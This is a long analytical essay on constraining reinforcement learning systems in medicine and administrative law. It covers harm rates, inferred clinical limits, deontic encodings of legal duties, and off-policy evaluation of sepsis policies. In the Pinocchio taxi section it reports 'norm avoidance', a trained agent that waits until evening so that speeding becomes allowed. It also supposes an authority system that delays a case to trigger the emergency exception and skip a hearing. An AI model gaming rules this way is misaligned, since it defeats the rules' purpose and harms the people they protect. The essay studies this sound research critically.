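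A limit on the average total gives weak protection here because some patients can still go far beyond it, as they can with an average limit on violations. In their experiments for *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) found several strategies whose average total was within the limit but whose total had more than a one-in-five chance of exceeding it.

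They also prove that the chance of exceeding a total can't be calculated one stage at a time. Suppose that at each of two stages, half the patients receive 80 units and half receive 40, with a cap of 130 on the total. If the same patients get the high dose both times, half of all patients reach 160 and exceed the cap. If every patient gets one high and one low dose, they all finish at 120, under the cap. The distribution of doses at each stage is the same in both cases.

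Kim and Jang therefore evaluate whole strategies. They estimate the outcome and the full distribution of the total for each strategy on a fixed list, discard those too likely to exceed the cap, and choose the best of the rest. The method can only choose strategies on the list, and it still allows some patients to exceed the cap, with a probability the designer sets.

### Harm to the individual

All these limits are based on counts of adverse events or doses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) instead defines a treatment as harmful if the patient does worse with it than she would have done with a specified alternative. Under this definition, a treatment with no side effects may still harm a patient if the alternative would have cured her. Severe side effects may not count as harm if she would have died on the alternative.

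Their example has four patients who face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery at the first point and medication at the second gives 29 and lowers this harm rate to a quarter. Comparing only average outcomes would favour the first plan without showing that it makes some patients worse off.

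Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. In the two-stage example, 60% recover with the added drug and 20% recover after a switch. Perhaps everyone whom the switch would cure would also recover with the added drug, so adding it harms nobody in this sense. Or perhaps none of them would, and adding it prevents recovery in the 20% of patients whom the switch would have cured. Both possibilities fit the trial results exactly, and a larger trial wouldn't show which is true.

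Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming how the two outcomes are related. If both follow a normal distribution, the harm rate of treatment a compared with alternative a′ is:

harm rate = Φ((r(a′) − r(a)) / σ), with σ² = σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρσ_aσ_a′

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is a treatment's average outcome for that kind of patient, and σ_a and σ_a′ measure how widely outcomes vary around those averages. No data can determine the correlation ρ. If a is better than a′ by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2, the harm rate is 36% when ρ is 0 and 13% when ρ is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range of values for ρ.

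To learn a policy, they subtract β times the harm rate from the outcome. The weakness of this penalty is that a large enough benefit outweighs it, although they show that for a given β there is a matching limit on expected harm. Their guarantee covers how close the learned policy's harm comes to that of the best policy under the same penalty, but does not limit how many people are harmed.

They tested the method on 60 months of records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With ρ at 0 and β at 5, the outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 8.1%. Assuming ρ was 0.5 or 1 gave harm rates of about 11%. The harm rate of the policy that ignored harm was 26.8% for all three values of ρ, although the formula implies that it should vary with ρ. The evaluation may have kept ρ fixed. If so, the results show how the assumption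 affects what the system learns but give little information about how many patients it would harm.

The two approaches address different problems. A stagewise limit helps a hospital that is causing too many episodes of low blood sugar. The harm rate is closer to answering a patient who asks whether she would have been better off with the other drug, but the answer depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

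### Where the limits come from

Guidelines are the obvious first source of treatment rules. The American Diabetes Association's standards recommend metformin as the first drug for type 2 diabetes and more intensive insulin for patients above their blood sugar target. Liu and colleagues relied on the same standards to leave treatment unchanged for patients who had reached the 7% target. For limits on low blood sugar, they used figures from the trial, including the average rate at each stage. Doctors and patients still have to decide whether future patients should accept the same rate, because the average only describes what happened to past patients.

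Clinicians can also set limits directly, but a sensible threshold can still produce a bad policy. Fang and colleagues used published medical knowledge to write a cost function that assigned a cost of one whenever fluids exceeded 2,000 mL in four hours or the vasopressor dose exceeded 1 µg per kg per minute. The policy they trained with it obeyed both caps but practically withheld the vasopressor, never recommending more than 0.0011 µg per kg per minute, when typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2. They blame the cost function, which penalizes a slight excess as much as a large one and does not account for what each patient can tolerate. They also had GPT-4 write a cost function, which added a penalty for sudden changes in dose.

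### Learning limits from what doctors did

Fang and colleagues prefer to infer the limits from clinicians' records. They reason that if doctors consistently pass up an action that would earn more reward, some limit probably explains it. Their system, the offline Constraint Transformer, learned from the intensive care records of 14,313 sepsis patients, with each record divided into four-hour steps.

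The researchers first train a model to predict the doctors' next action and the patient's next state. They then use it to generate courses of treatment with very high rewards and label these as violations, assuming that pursuing so much reward means breaking limits. A transformer, a neural network that can take in a whole sequence of treatment, then learns to assign low costs to the doctors' courses and high costs to the generated ones. Finally, the researchers train a policy to maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost below a cap, so the inferred limits hold only on average.

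Nobody checks whether a generated course is dangerous. A treatment better than anything the doctors tried would also earn a high reward, so the procedure would label it a violation.

In sepsis treatment, doctors gave vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg per kg per minute in 2.27% of cases, and an earlier reinforcement learning method recommended them in 7.44%. That method also recommended changes of more than 0.75 between steps in 21% of cases, against 2.45% for doctors. The Constraint Transformer's inferred limits were meant to prevent both, and they reduced both figures to zero. But the highest dose it recommended for any patient was 0.11, near the bottom of the typical range. This may well be too conservative for patients whose blood pressure stays dangerously low at that dose, although Fang and colleagues say it is not.

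Their other results are hard to reconcile with that one. The policy's vasopressor doses typically differed from the doctors' by 1.13, whereas a policy of giving none differed by 0.32. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 could therefore differ by at most 0.43 on the same patients and scale. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to caution, but caution can't account for it. They also applied two methods of off-policy evaluation, which uses data produced by one policy to estimate how another would perform. The Constraint Transformer came first of ten policies under weighted importance sampling and last under the doubly robust estimate.

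Fang and colleagues also report an improvement of 8.85 percentage points over the earlier method on a measure of their own. They take equal numbers of patients who lived and died, select the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's, and calculate the percentage who survived. Random selection would give about 50%. The Constraint Transformer scored 60.0% and the earlier method 51.2%, but the same underlying model with no limits scored 58.9%, so the inferred limits added only about one point. With GPT-4's cost function, the model scored 56.4%. The measure favours low doses if patients who survive tend to be less ill and need less of the drug.

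The ventilation experiment used seven settings each for air pressure and oxygen. The Constraint Transformer scored 0.86 under weighted importance sampling, higher than the other learned policies, but setting both to maximum for every patient scored 1.01. No clinician would ventilate patients that way, so this result is stronger evidence that the estimate is unreliable than that maximum settings are better.

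### Do inferred limits copy doctors' mistakes?

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the doctors' decisions were optimal, both in obeying the limits and in earning reward. But they also classify some of the doctors' doses as unsafe, which contradicts this assumption. Those doses were rare, and the learned policy didn't reproduce them, which is some evidence that occasional errors don't distort what the system learns.

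The system can, however, learn errors that most doctors share. If a whole hospital gives too much fluid, nearly every course of treatment labelled as good includes the excess, and the system learns to give it only a small penalty. If doctors avoid a useful drug out of habit, or because the pharmacy seldom stocks it, the system may learn to treat the drug as forbidden. The records look the same whether doctors avoided a treatment because it was dangerous or because it was unavailable.

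Fang and colleagues found that patients with higher inferred costs died more often, and they take this as evidence that the costs reflect the quality of decisions. But the costs also rise with lactate and with a standard score of organ failure, both of which measure how ill the patient is. Very ill patients die more often even when their doctors do everything right, so the cost function may be measuring severe illness instead of unsafe treatment.

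To test directly whether inferred limits permit mistakes that doctors share, researchers could use a simulator in which the right treatment is known. They could create records from simulated doctors who all make the same mistake, infer limits from those records, and check whether the limits permit the mistake. Fang and colleagues couldn't use existing simulators because they lack expert records. Without such a test, inferred limits are more useful for raising questions than for enforcement. If the system gives a treatment a high penalty, a clinician can ask why colleagues avoid it and write down a limit if there is a medical reason.

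## Writing legal rules so that a learning system can be checked against them

The statute contains the benefits office's notice rule, so nobody has to infer it from what officials did. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, argues that inferring rules from behaviour may suit unwritten customs, but regulated work has a written source. However, some kinds of law are much harder than others to turn into constraints.

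### What a checker needs for each kind of law

Ashton, a computer scientist rather than a lawyer, sorts laws by whether they concern states, causes, actions, likely results or aims. The list is incomplete, but it shows why a speed limit is easier to encode than a law against fraud.

The simplest laws forbid a state, such as driving above 30 miles per hour in a town. Checking this rule requires only the car's current speed and the type of road. Most research on safe reinforcement learning has dealt with limits of this kind. Even these limits can depend on context. For example, a solid central line forbids overtaking, but overtaking may be allowed when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane. To stay within a speed limit, a system may also need to predict the car's speed a short time ahead, because one doing 29 miles per hour downhill can exceed the limit before the next decision.

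Other laws forbid causing a particular state. The UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets, but markets also become disorderly for other reasons. If prices collapse a second after an algorithm sells, the price record looks the same whether or not the sale caused the collapse, so the checker needs a causal model to estimate what would have happened without the sale. Under Ashton's test, the system breaks the rule if the forbidden state occurred and the system's actions foreseeably caused it. Punishing the system for every disorderly market would be easier, but would often penalize it for disorder it didn't cause.

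Careless driving is an offence even if nobody gets hurt, so a checker has to look at a sequence of actions. A policy given only the present state can't distinguish a lawful sequence from an unlawful one, just as the benefits office's policy can't follow the notice rule if the file has no date of notice. The designer can add a field for each relevant past fact, but Ashton notes that this becomes inefficient when there are many such laws. Twenty yes-or-no fields multiply the number of possible states by about a million. For some offences, such as causing death by careless driving, the checker needs to establish both what the driver did and whether it caused the death.

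Laws against attempts and conspiracy apply even if the harm never happens. The checker therefore has to estimate what the conduct was likely to lead to, which depends partly on what the system would have done next. This requires the system's policy and a forecast, as well as the record of what the system did.

Intent is the hardest part of a legal rule to check. Spoofing, for example, is the offence of placing orders on a market while intending to cancel them. An honest trader who changes her mind can leave the same record as a spoofer: an order, a movement in price and a cancellation. Ashton proposes that a system directly intends a result if its action foreseeably causes that result and the system aims at it. The values it assigns to different states give some evidence of its aims. But many systems, including those that use ordinary Q-learning, have no model of what follows an action, so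 there is no expectation to examine. An outside expert could judge what was foreseeable instead. It is uncertain whether a court would accept either test, because lawyers have deliberately left intent without a precise definition. In 2021 Ashton knew of no formal language that could express intent.

### Duties, exceptions and what follows a breach

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. O(p) means that p is obligatory, F(p) that it is forbidden and P(p) that it is permitted. In the standard version each can be defined from the first:

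F(p) = O(¬p)

P(p) = ¬O(¬p)

A condition goes after a bar, so F(suspend | no notice) forbids suspension when there has been no notice.

Standard deontic logic handles legal material badly. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) gives the example of a woman who has arranged to meet a friend for dinner but has to take her child to hospital. Most people would say that the hospital comes first. In standard deontic logic, however, the two duties contradict each other, and a contradiction makes every act obligatory, even an unrelated one such as robbing the restaurant.

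Defeasible logic avoids this by letting one rule defeat another. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The prohibition is a defeasible rule, which holds unless something defeats it. The permission is a defeater, which blocks the prohibition without creating a duty of its own. A machine also needs definitions that a human driver would take for granted, such as "turning right counts as proceeding" and "moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe".

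Exceptions are easy to confuse with contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise when another duty is broken. The usual example is a set of rules for holiday cottages: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The seaside rule is an exception, so a seaside owner may have a fence without breaking the rules. An inland owner with a fence is in breach even if it is white, because painting it white is only the least she can do to remedy the breach. Hatschka and colleagues warn that an encoder who treats the white-fence rule as an exception at least partly loses the original prohibition.

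### Encoding the right to be heard

Suppose a city authority can close unsafe buildings. It must hear the owner before deciding. In an emergency it may decide first, but it must then hear the owner within seven days. In defeasible deontic logic, ⇒O introduces a duty that holds unless something defeats it, and ⇝O introduces a defeater:

r1: ¬heard ⇒O ¬decide

r2: emergency ⇝O decide

r3: decided in emergency, ¬heard, day 7 ⇒O hear

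| Facts in the file | What follows |
|---|---|
| Owner not heard, no emergency | r1 forbids a decision |
| Owner not heard, emergency | r2 blocks r1, so the authority may decide |
| Decided in an emergency, owner still not heard on day 7 | r3 requires a hearing that day |
| Decided without an emergency, owner not heard | The authority has broken r1, but no rule requires a hearing afterwards |

The last row exposes a gap. The seven-day duty looks like a contrary-to-duty obligation, but it isn't one, because deciding first in an emergency breaks no rule. The real breach is closing the building with no emergency and no hearing, and the encoding gives that owner less than it gives the owner in an emergency. A lawyer would probably say that the authority still has to hear her. If so, the encoder has to add a fourth rule:

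r4: decided without emergency, ¬heard ⇒O hear

This rule must not cancel r1. The late hearing is owed, but the authority still broke the law when it decided.

The encoder also has to settle whether "decide first" is a permission or a duty. The defeater r2 makes it a permission. To make it a duty, the encoder would have to write the rule with the ordinary arrow and give it a higher priority than r1. Without that priority, the two rules would block each other, and neither a duty to decide nor a prohibition on deciding would follow.

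The third rule depends on whether there was an emergency when the authority decided. If builders prop up the wall on day two, the field for the building's current state changes to "safe", and a system that reads only that field loses the reason for the hearing. The file therefore has to keep a record of the emergency. The rule also has no effect before day seven. If the hearing room is full that day, the breach is unavoidable, so a good policy has to book the room earlier. A prover that checks one action at a time won't detect this problem in advance, but a learning system might.

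### From a proof to a punishment

Neufeld and three co-authors built a "normative supervisor" in 2021 to filter out forbidden actions. In the 2022 paper Neufeld uses it to train a system instead, so that formal rules supply part of the training reward. Applied to the building example, it works like this:

1. The system is in some state and chooses an action, such as closing the building.
2. A labelling function lists the facts that are true in that state, such as "not heard" and "no emergency". The supervisor doesn't need a model of how the world will respond.
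3. The supervisor translates these facts and the norms into a theory, a set of logical statements. It adds that the system can take only one action at a time, so a duty to hear the owner now also forbids waiting.
4. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out what follows. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the theory.
5. If the prover derives that the chosen action is forbidden, the system receives a punishment, and otherwise it receives zero:

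R_N(s, a) = −1 if the theory for state s proves that a is forbidden, and 0 otherwise

The system keeps two estimates for every action, one of future reward from its task and one of future punishment. Neufeld tested two ways of combining them. The first adds them with a weight on the punishment. The second gives punishment strict priority by keeping only the actions with the least expected punishment, then picking the one with the most expected reward.

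Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies count as ethical. Doubling it doubles every policy's total punishment, so their ranking by punishment stays the same. Designers who use the strict ordering therefore don't have to find a punishment large enough to outweigh any gain, but those who use the weighted sum still have to find a large enough weight. In the weighted sum, halving the punishment has the same effect as halving the weight.

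The word "ethical" is also weaker here than it sounds. Neufeld calls a policy ethical if it incurs the least possible punishment, with later punishments discounted. When every available policy breaks some rule, the one that incurs the least punishment still counts as ethical.

### Pac-Man under a duty of benevolence

Neufeld tested the method on a small version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. Winning earned 500 points and losing subtracted 500. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man could also eat the ghost for another 200. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under two further definitions, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person. The prover had to combine these to conclude that a move was forbidden.

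After 9,000 training games, Neufeld ran 1,000 test games. A system trained without the norms ate 851 ghosts. The systems trained with punishment ate 142, with identical results for both ways of combining the estimates. When the supervisor also blocked forbidden moves during the test games, the total fell to one, so nearly all of the 142 violations were avoidable. In theory, training should find the policy with the least punishment, but it had not done so after 9,000 games.

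In a larger maze with two ghosts, the system had to estimate values from a few features of the position. Punishment with the weighted sum reduced the number of ghosts eaten in 1,000 games from about 1,670 to 34. The version that gave avoiding punishment strict priority never left its starting point, because that was the only place where it could not break the rule. A city authority could similarly comply with a rule against closing buildings without a hearing by never closing any.

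Adding a permission caused a different failure. Neufeld changed the norms to allow Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one and retrained the system, but it still avoided both. The prover had applied the permission correctly, but the features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour, so the system could not learn the difference. With separate features for each colour, it ate about 813 blue ghosts in 1,000 games, but also 20 orange ones. The original failure would recur if a prover could distinguish emergencies from ordinary cases but the learning system's inputs did not record the difference.

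These failures occur even though the logic is correct. The proof establishes that an action was forbidden, but the system still learns about the punishment by incurring it, as with any other penalty. The published counts leave out whatever Pac-Man ate in the 9,000 training games. In the building example, each violation during training would mean that the authority had unlawfully closed an owner's building.

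Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the norm as a formula that the policy must satisfy, instead of punishing violations. The formula might require, for example, that with probability at least 0.99 the authority hears the owner before it decides. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the formula, but it may find one that is better than similar policies and not the best overall. They leave conflicts between norms for later work. The formula can express forecasts, which laws on attempts require, but the result is only as good as the probabilities in the model. A threshold of 0.99 also allows up to one unlawful decision in a hundred.

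### The taxi that waited for evening

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, uses Neufeld's two estimates but replaces the supervisor with a judge that weighs arguments from several parties. In the main example, a self-driving taxi is forbidden to stop on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are exempt, and the police argue that the exemption does not apply when there is a parking space nearby. The judge accepts every argument that no other argument attacks, rejects the arguments that those defeat, and repeats this with the rest. If there is a parking space nearby, the police argument defeats the company's, so the prohibition stands and the taxi receives a punishment of −1 for stopping.

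The taxi trained for two million steps on a small grid and chose at random at least 10% of the time, so at least about 200,000 of its actions were random. Violations were frequent at first and became rarer. In one version of the task, the finished policy committed none and earned 140.5 points, the highest score possible, but in a way nobody intended. Speeding was forbidden unless the taxi was late, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late. Waiting before the pickup carried no penalty in this version, so the taxi waited until evening to collect its passenger and then drove fast.

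Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. I think it is the most important finding here for law, because the violation count was zero and the checker worked as designed. If an authority's system earned points for closing cases quickly, it could likewise leave a file alone until the building became dangerous, then use the emergency exception to skip the hearing.

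Neufeld had already described part of the problem. When a stronger duty defeats a weaker one, the supervisor treats following the stronger duty as full compliance. That is right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but less clearly right when the system's own earlier choices created the conflict. A drafter could add that the emergency exception doesn't apply if the authority caused the emergency by delay. But this turns an easy rule about recorded facts into a rule about causes, so the checker would need a causal model. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance, but describes them as a first step.

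### Vague terms

"Emergency" and "hearing" are both vague, and so far the encoding has treated them as yes-or-no inputs that a person supplies. People who formalise legal rules usually reply that a vague term can be defined piece by piece, for example by counting anything within one metre as "unsafe". Anyone can then read the definition and object to it. A court can more easily strike out "a phone call of two minutes counts as a hearing" than find the same assumption inside a neural network.

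However, such definitions cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Neufeld's norms list one thing that is not benevolent but never define benevolence, so the prover detects no violation in anything else. A punishment of zero can therefore mean either that an action is lawful or that nobody considered it. For a right such as the right to be heard, reversing this default would be safer, so that the system acts alone only when the prover can derive a permission and otherwise passes the file to an officer. This would send more files to officers, especially at first.

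Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, make a useful distinction between structure and judgement. They study quality control in drug manufacturing, where a company must investigate each fault, find its cause and correct it. Software can ensure that the investigation comes before the correction and that someone who did not carry out the investigation approves the correction. It can't verify that the correction deals with the real cause. They make the same point about a language model that classifies a fault as minor, major or critical. Software can check that the answer is one of the three and that "critical" triggers a report to the regulator, but the answer can still be wrong.

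### Conflicting rules

Ashton expects that a system subject to many laws will sometimes have to break one to obey another, and suggests ranking the laws. Hatschka and colleagues give a method for this. Their program gives each possible combination of duties and actions a penalty for the norms it violates, then selects the combination with the lowest penalty. Norms at a higher level always outweigh those below. Within a level, norms are weighted so that several lesser duties together can match a greater one.

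The ranking of rules was tested in Pac-Man as a filter on a trained player's moves. The highest rule forbade Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. A lower rule forbade him to eat the orange ghost unless he had already eaten one, and another required him to stop for one move after eating any ghost. Across 1,000 games, he ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones. Some violations were unavoidable, for instance when two frightened ghosts had cornered him. The ranking worked as intended, but in a game the designer can choose the ranking freely.

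In law, somebody has to justify ranking one duty above another. Some statutes and higher court decisions provide a ranking, but often nobody has ranked two duties until a case requires it. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all duties as comparable and that some may not be. Rombach and colleagues say that no solution exists for combining constraints from several sets of regulations, such as European drug manufacturing rules, international standards and the EU's AI Act.

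How a system handles an unresolved conflict therefore matters a great deal. In Alcaraz's design, a ranking of the parties breaks ties between their arguments. If a norm's status is still undecided after that, the judge treats the norm as not applying and records no violation. This may be tolerable for a taxi, but it would mean that the building's owner gets no hearing whenever the arguments are evenly balanced.

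Duties that arise when another duty is broken pose a further problem if both duties govern the same choice. Suppose an authority that closes a building without a hearing must at least give written reasons in the order. Closing with reasons is better than closing without them, but Neufeld's supervisor punishes both equally because both break the duty to hear the owner first. Neufeld suggests grading punishments by how much of the law an action breaks, but leaves open whether a system could learn from such punishments. The late hearing under r4 doesn't have this problem, because it comes at a later step, when the file already records the breach.

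### Judicial discretion and changes in the law

Many statutes give a judge or official a choice, such as whether to extend a deadline when it is just to do so. Ashton's answer to uncertainty in general is that legal questions, unlike ethical ones, are always eventually settled by a court. This is true, and it gives designers something definite to test against, but the system has to act before the court rules.

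Alcaraz responds by including the disagreement in the system, with each party's arguments written out. An investigator can later see which argument prevailed and why. This doesn't reproduce a judge's discretion, because the designer fixes the arguments and their ranking before the case arises, whereas a judge can hear an argument that nobody anticipated. A less ambitious encoding treats the judge's decision as a fact. For example, the constraint could be "no late filing unless a judge has granted an extension", and the machine would check only that the extension exists.

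When the law changes, the rules are easier to update than the policy. If the legislature shortens seven days to five, an encoder can edit r3 in a minute, and the prover will then apply the new deadline. The encoder may also need to keep the old rule for decisions made before the change. But the policy was trained with penalties based on the seven-day rule, so it will keep booking hearings for day six until somebody retrains it.

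Alcaraz partly solves this by giving an operator a switch for each norm. The switches change at random during training, so the system learns how to behave with each norm on or off. In the taxi tests, lateness normally suspended the speed limit, but the system obeyed the limit when an operator switched it back on. The switches work only for norms present during training. Alcaraz says adding a new norm afterwards isn't feasible, because the system would never have learned what the norm requires. An authority that relies on a learned policy therefore has to plan for retraining and run a checker that uses the current norms in the meantime.

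### Which rules can be encoded now

Computers have been able to apply parts of statutes for decades. Hatschka and colleagues cite an early program that encoded the British Nationality Act and worked out whether the Act applied to a particular person. The program did not reason about duties or look for the best lawful course of action, both of which a learning system needs to do.

Designers can now encode rules about the order of steps, deadlines, required approvals, separation of duties and limits on recorded amounts. They can also encode an exception if the file records the fact that triggers it, and a duty that follows a breach if the file records the breach. Most of administrative procedure has rules of this kind. The rule in the hearing example can be encoded if an official enters whether there was an emergency and whether a hearing took place.

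Checking rules about causing harm requires a causal model that experts will defend, and checking laws on attempts also requires reliable forecasts. A designer might be able to check either kind of rule in a narrow setting, such as one type of trading. I would not rely on any current encoding of intent, because there is no agreed definition for a checker to apply. If a rule depends on whether something was adequate, reasonable or just, a machine can check that the responsible person made the judgement and recorded the reasons, but that person or a court must decide whether the reasons were good enough.

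## Learning from past patient records

Encoded rules can rule out treatments, but they don't show which of the permitted ones works best. Most designers in medicine use old records to find out, since nobody wants to try a new strategy on patients without some evidence in its favour. But the records contain only what doctors chose to do, and a learner searching for the highest estimated value tends to find it among the options with the fewest records.

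### Why rare treatments look good

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies on data from 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Every four hours, a policy chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible treatments. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Doctors had treated most of those patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm learned to favor minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried on them, over treatments with known bad results.

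Small samples add to the problem. In their main experiments, the researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, which gives 18,750 combinations of group and treatment. The training data held roughly 200,000 decisions, or about eleven per combination, and many combinations must have had far fewer because doctors mostly repeat a few standard treatments. Suppose a treatment saves half the patients in some group, and the records contain three who received it. One time in eight, all three survive and the estimate is 100%. Q-learning takes the highest estimate in each state, so it selects treatments that look better than they are by chance, then uses their inflated values to judge earlier decisions. A system that learned online would try the treatment, see patients die and lower its estimate, but one that learns offline gets no new results to correct the error.

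Leaving treatment options out of the model can also distort what a system learns. When Gottesman and colleagues restricted a learner to deciding when to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than the doctors had. It could identify patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the learner could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

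### Staying close to past practice, and pessimism

The simplest remedy is to let the policy choose only from treatments that doctors gave to similar patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes this restriction. A softer version imitates the doctors' decisions without inventing new ones, but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) weight each recorded decision by exp(A/3), where A is its estimated advantage over the average decision in that state. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death. A decision with an advantage of 0.6 counts 1.22 times in training, and one with an advantage of −0.6 counts 0.82 times.

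Pessimism works on the value estimates instead. The learner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, u, before it compares treatments:

pessimistic value = Q(s, a) − c × u(s, a)

Suppose 60% of the 400 patients who received one treatment survived, as did four of the five who received another. The standard errors are about 2.4 and 18 percentage points. Subtracting two standard errors (c = 2) from each survival rate gives 55% and 44%, so the learner chooses the first treatment, which has more evidence. Conservative Q-learning has a similar effect because it lowers the estimates for actions missing from the records during training. *POLAR* (2025) applies pessimism to dynamic treatment regimes, using a model of how patients respond.

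Both remedies protect against thin evidence, not against danger. A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate of a rare treatment's value even if the treatment is harmless, but doesn't lower its estimate for a common mistake. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) also object that restricting only the actions doesn't control where a series of them leads. A slightly generous dose of fluid is ordinary at any one step, but eighteen in a row may leave a patient in a state unlike any in the records.

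A learner that trains inside a model of patients can perform very badly if nothing keeps it close to the recorded data. In tests by Yan and colleagues, one such learner changed the fluid dose by an average of 167,000 between four-hour steps, compared with 648 for doctors. If the units are millilitres, as they usually are in this data, the learner's average change was 167 litres. Restricting it to familiar states and actions reduced the average change to 985.

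### How a few patients come to dominate an estimate

Before anyone uses a new policy, researchers can estimate its value from the doctors' records by off-policy evaluation. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives each recorded patient a weight:

w = product over all decisions of π_new(a | s) / π_doctor(a | s)

estimated value = (1/N) × sum of w × R

R is the patient's total reward and N is the number of patients. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose the treatment a patient received, that patient's reward counts twice. With enough data, the estimate is correct on average, provided the recorded state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

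Suppose doctors give a vasopressor with probability 0.2 at each of four decisions, and the new policy would give it with probability 0.9. Each time a patient received the drug, the weight is multiplied by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Each time a patient did not, it is multiplied by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. A typical group of 1,000 patients would look like this:

| Times the patient received the drug | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
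|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 410 | 70% |
| 3 | 26 | 11.4 | 25% |
| 2 | 154 | 0.32 | 4% |
| 0 or 1 | 818 | below 0.01 | 0.3% |

Two patients carry 70% of the weight. Assume that the other patients, weighted in the same way, have a survival rate of 75%, and divide by the total weight instead of N, as the more stable "weighted" version of the method does. The policy's estimated survival is then 93% if both of those patients lived, 57% if one died and 22% if both died. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

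effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Here it is 4.0, so 1,000 records are worth about as much as four patients.

Real courses of treatment involve more decisions, and the loss is usually greater. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy that recommends a single treatment at each step, so a patient counted only if the doctors had matched it at every step. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted. Those patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group, so the estimate mostly described people with unusually short stays. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, the effective sample size was 93.6 for 44,894 patients, and the largest weight was about 10¹⁵.

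The weights also depend on π_doctor, which researchers have to estimate. Yu and colleagues call the quality of that estimate critical. If the estimate is 10% too low at each of 13 decisions, the patient's weight comes out almost four times as large as it should be.

Doubly robust methods reduce the variation by combining the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that they still suffer when the effective sample size is small. Using a model alone also gives steadier estimates, but they may be consistently wrong. For example, Gottesman and colleagues used a model to estimate the learned policy's value at about 70, on a scale where the doctors' policy was worth about 30 and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50 if stays were equally long.

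### The AI Clinician and its critics

In November 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. The system learned to treat sepsis from intensive care records, and importance sampling suggested its choices were better than the doctors'. Patients died least often when the doses they received matched its recommendations. Many later studies adopted its four-hour interval between decisions and its reward for survival.

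Three of its authors, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had also co-written the paper by Gottesman and colleagues six months earlier, which gave reasons to distrust both kinds of evidence. That paper plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a learned policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but this did not show that the policy was good, because a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody produced the same pattern. The pattern arose because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and because most recommended doses were so small on the scale of the plot that all three policies looked much like no treatment.

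Importance sampling did little better. Under one weighted estimator, the learned policy scored higher than the doctors. Under a second, which did not use a model of outcomes, the learned policy had no clear advantage and never treating scored highest. The score for never treating was based only on patients who had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with. The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the sorting of patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments.

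Jeter and colleagues then challenged the AI Clinician directly. Its developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that importance sampling relies on periods of care when the system and the doctors agree, and that little can be inferred where they differ, whichever was right. They saw no sign that the method favoured the system by selecting the least sick patients, but accepted that their estimator and its confidence interval might be biased. The lack of evidence where the system and the doctors differ is a major limitation, because those are the decisions for which hospitals would want such a system.

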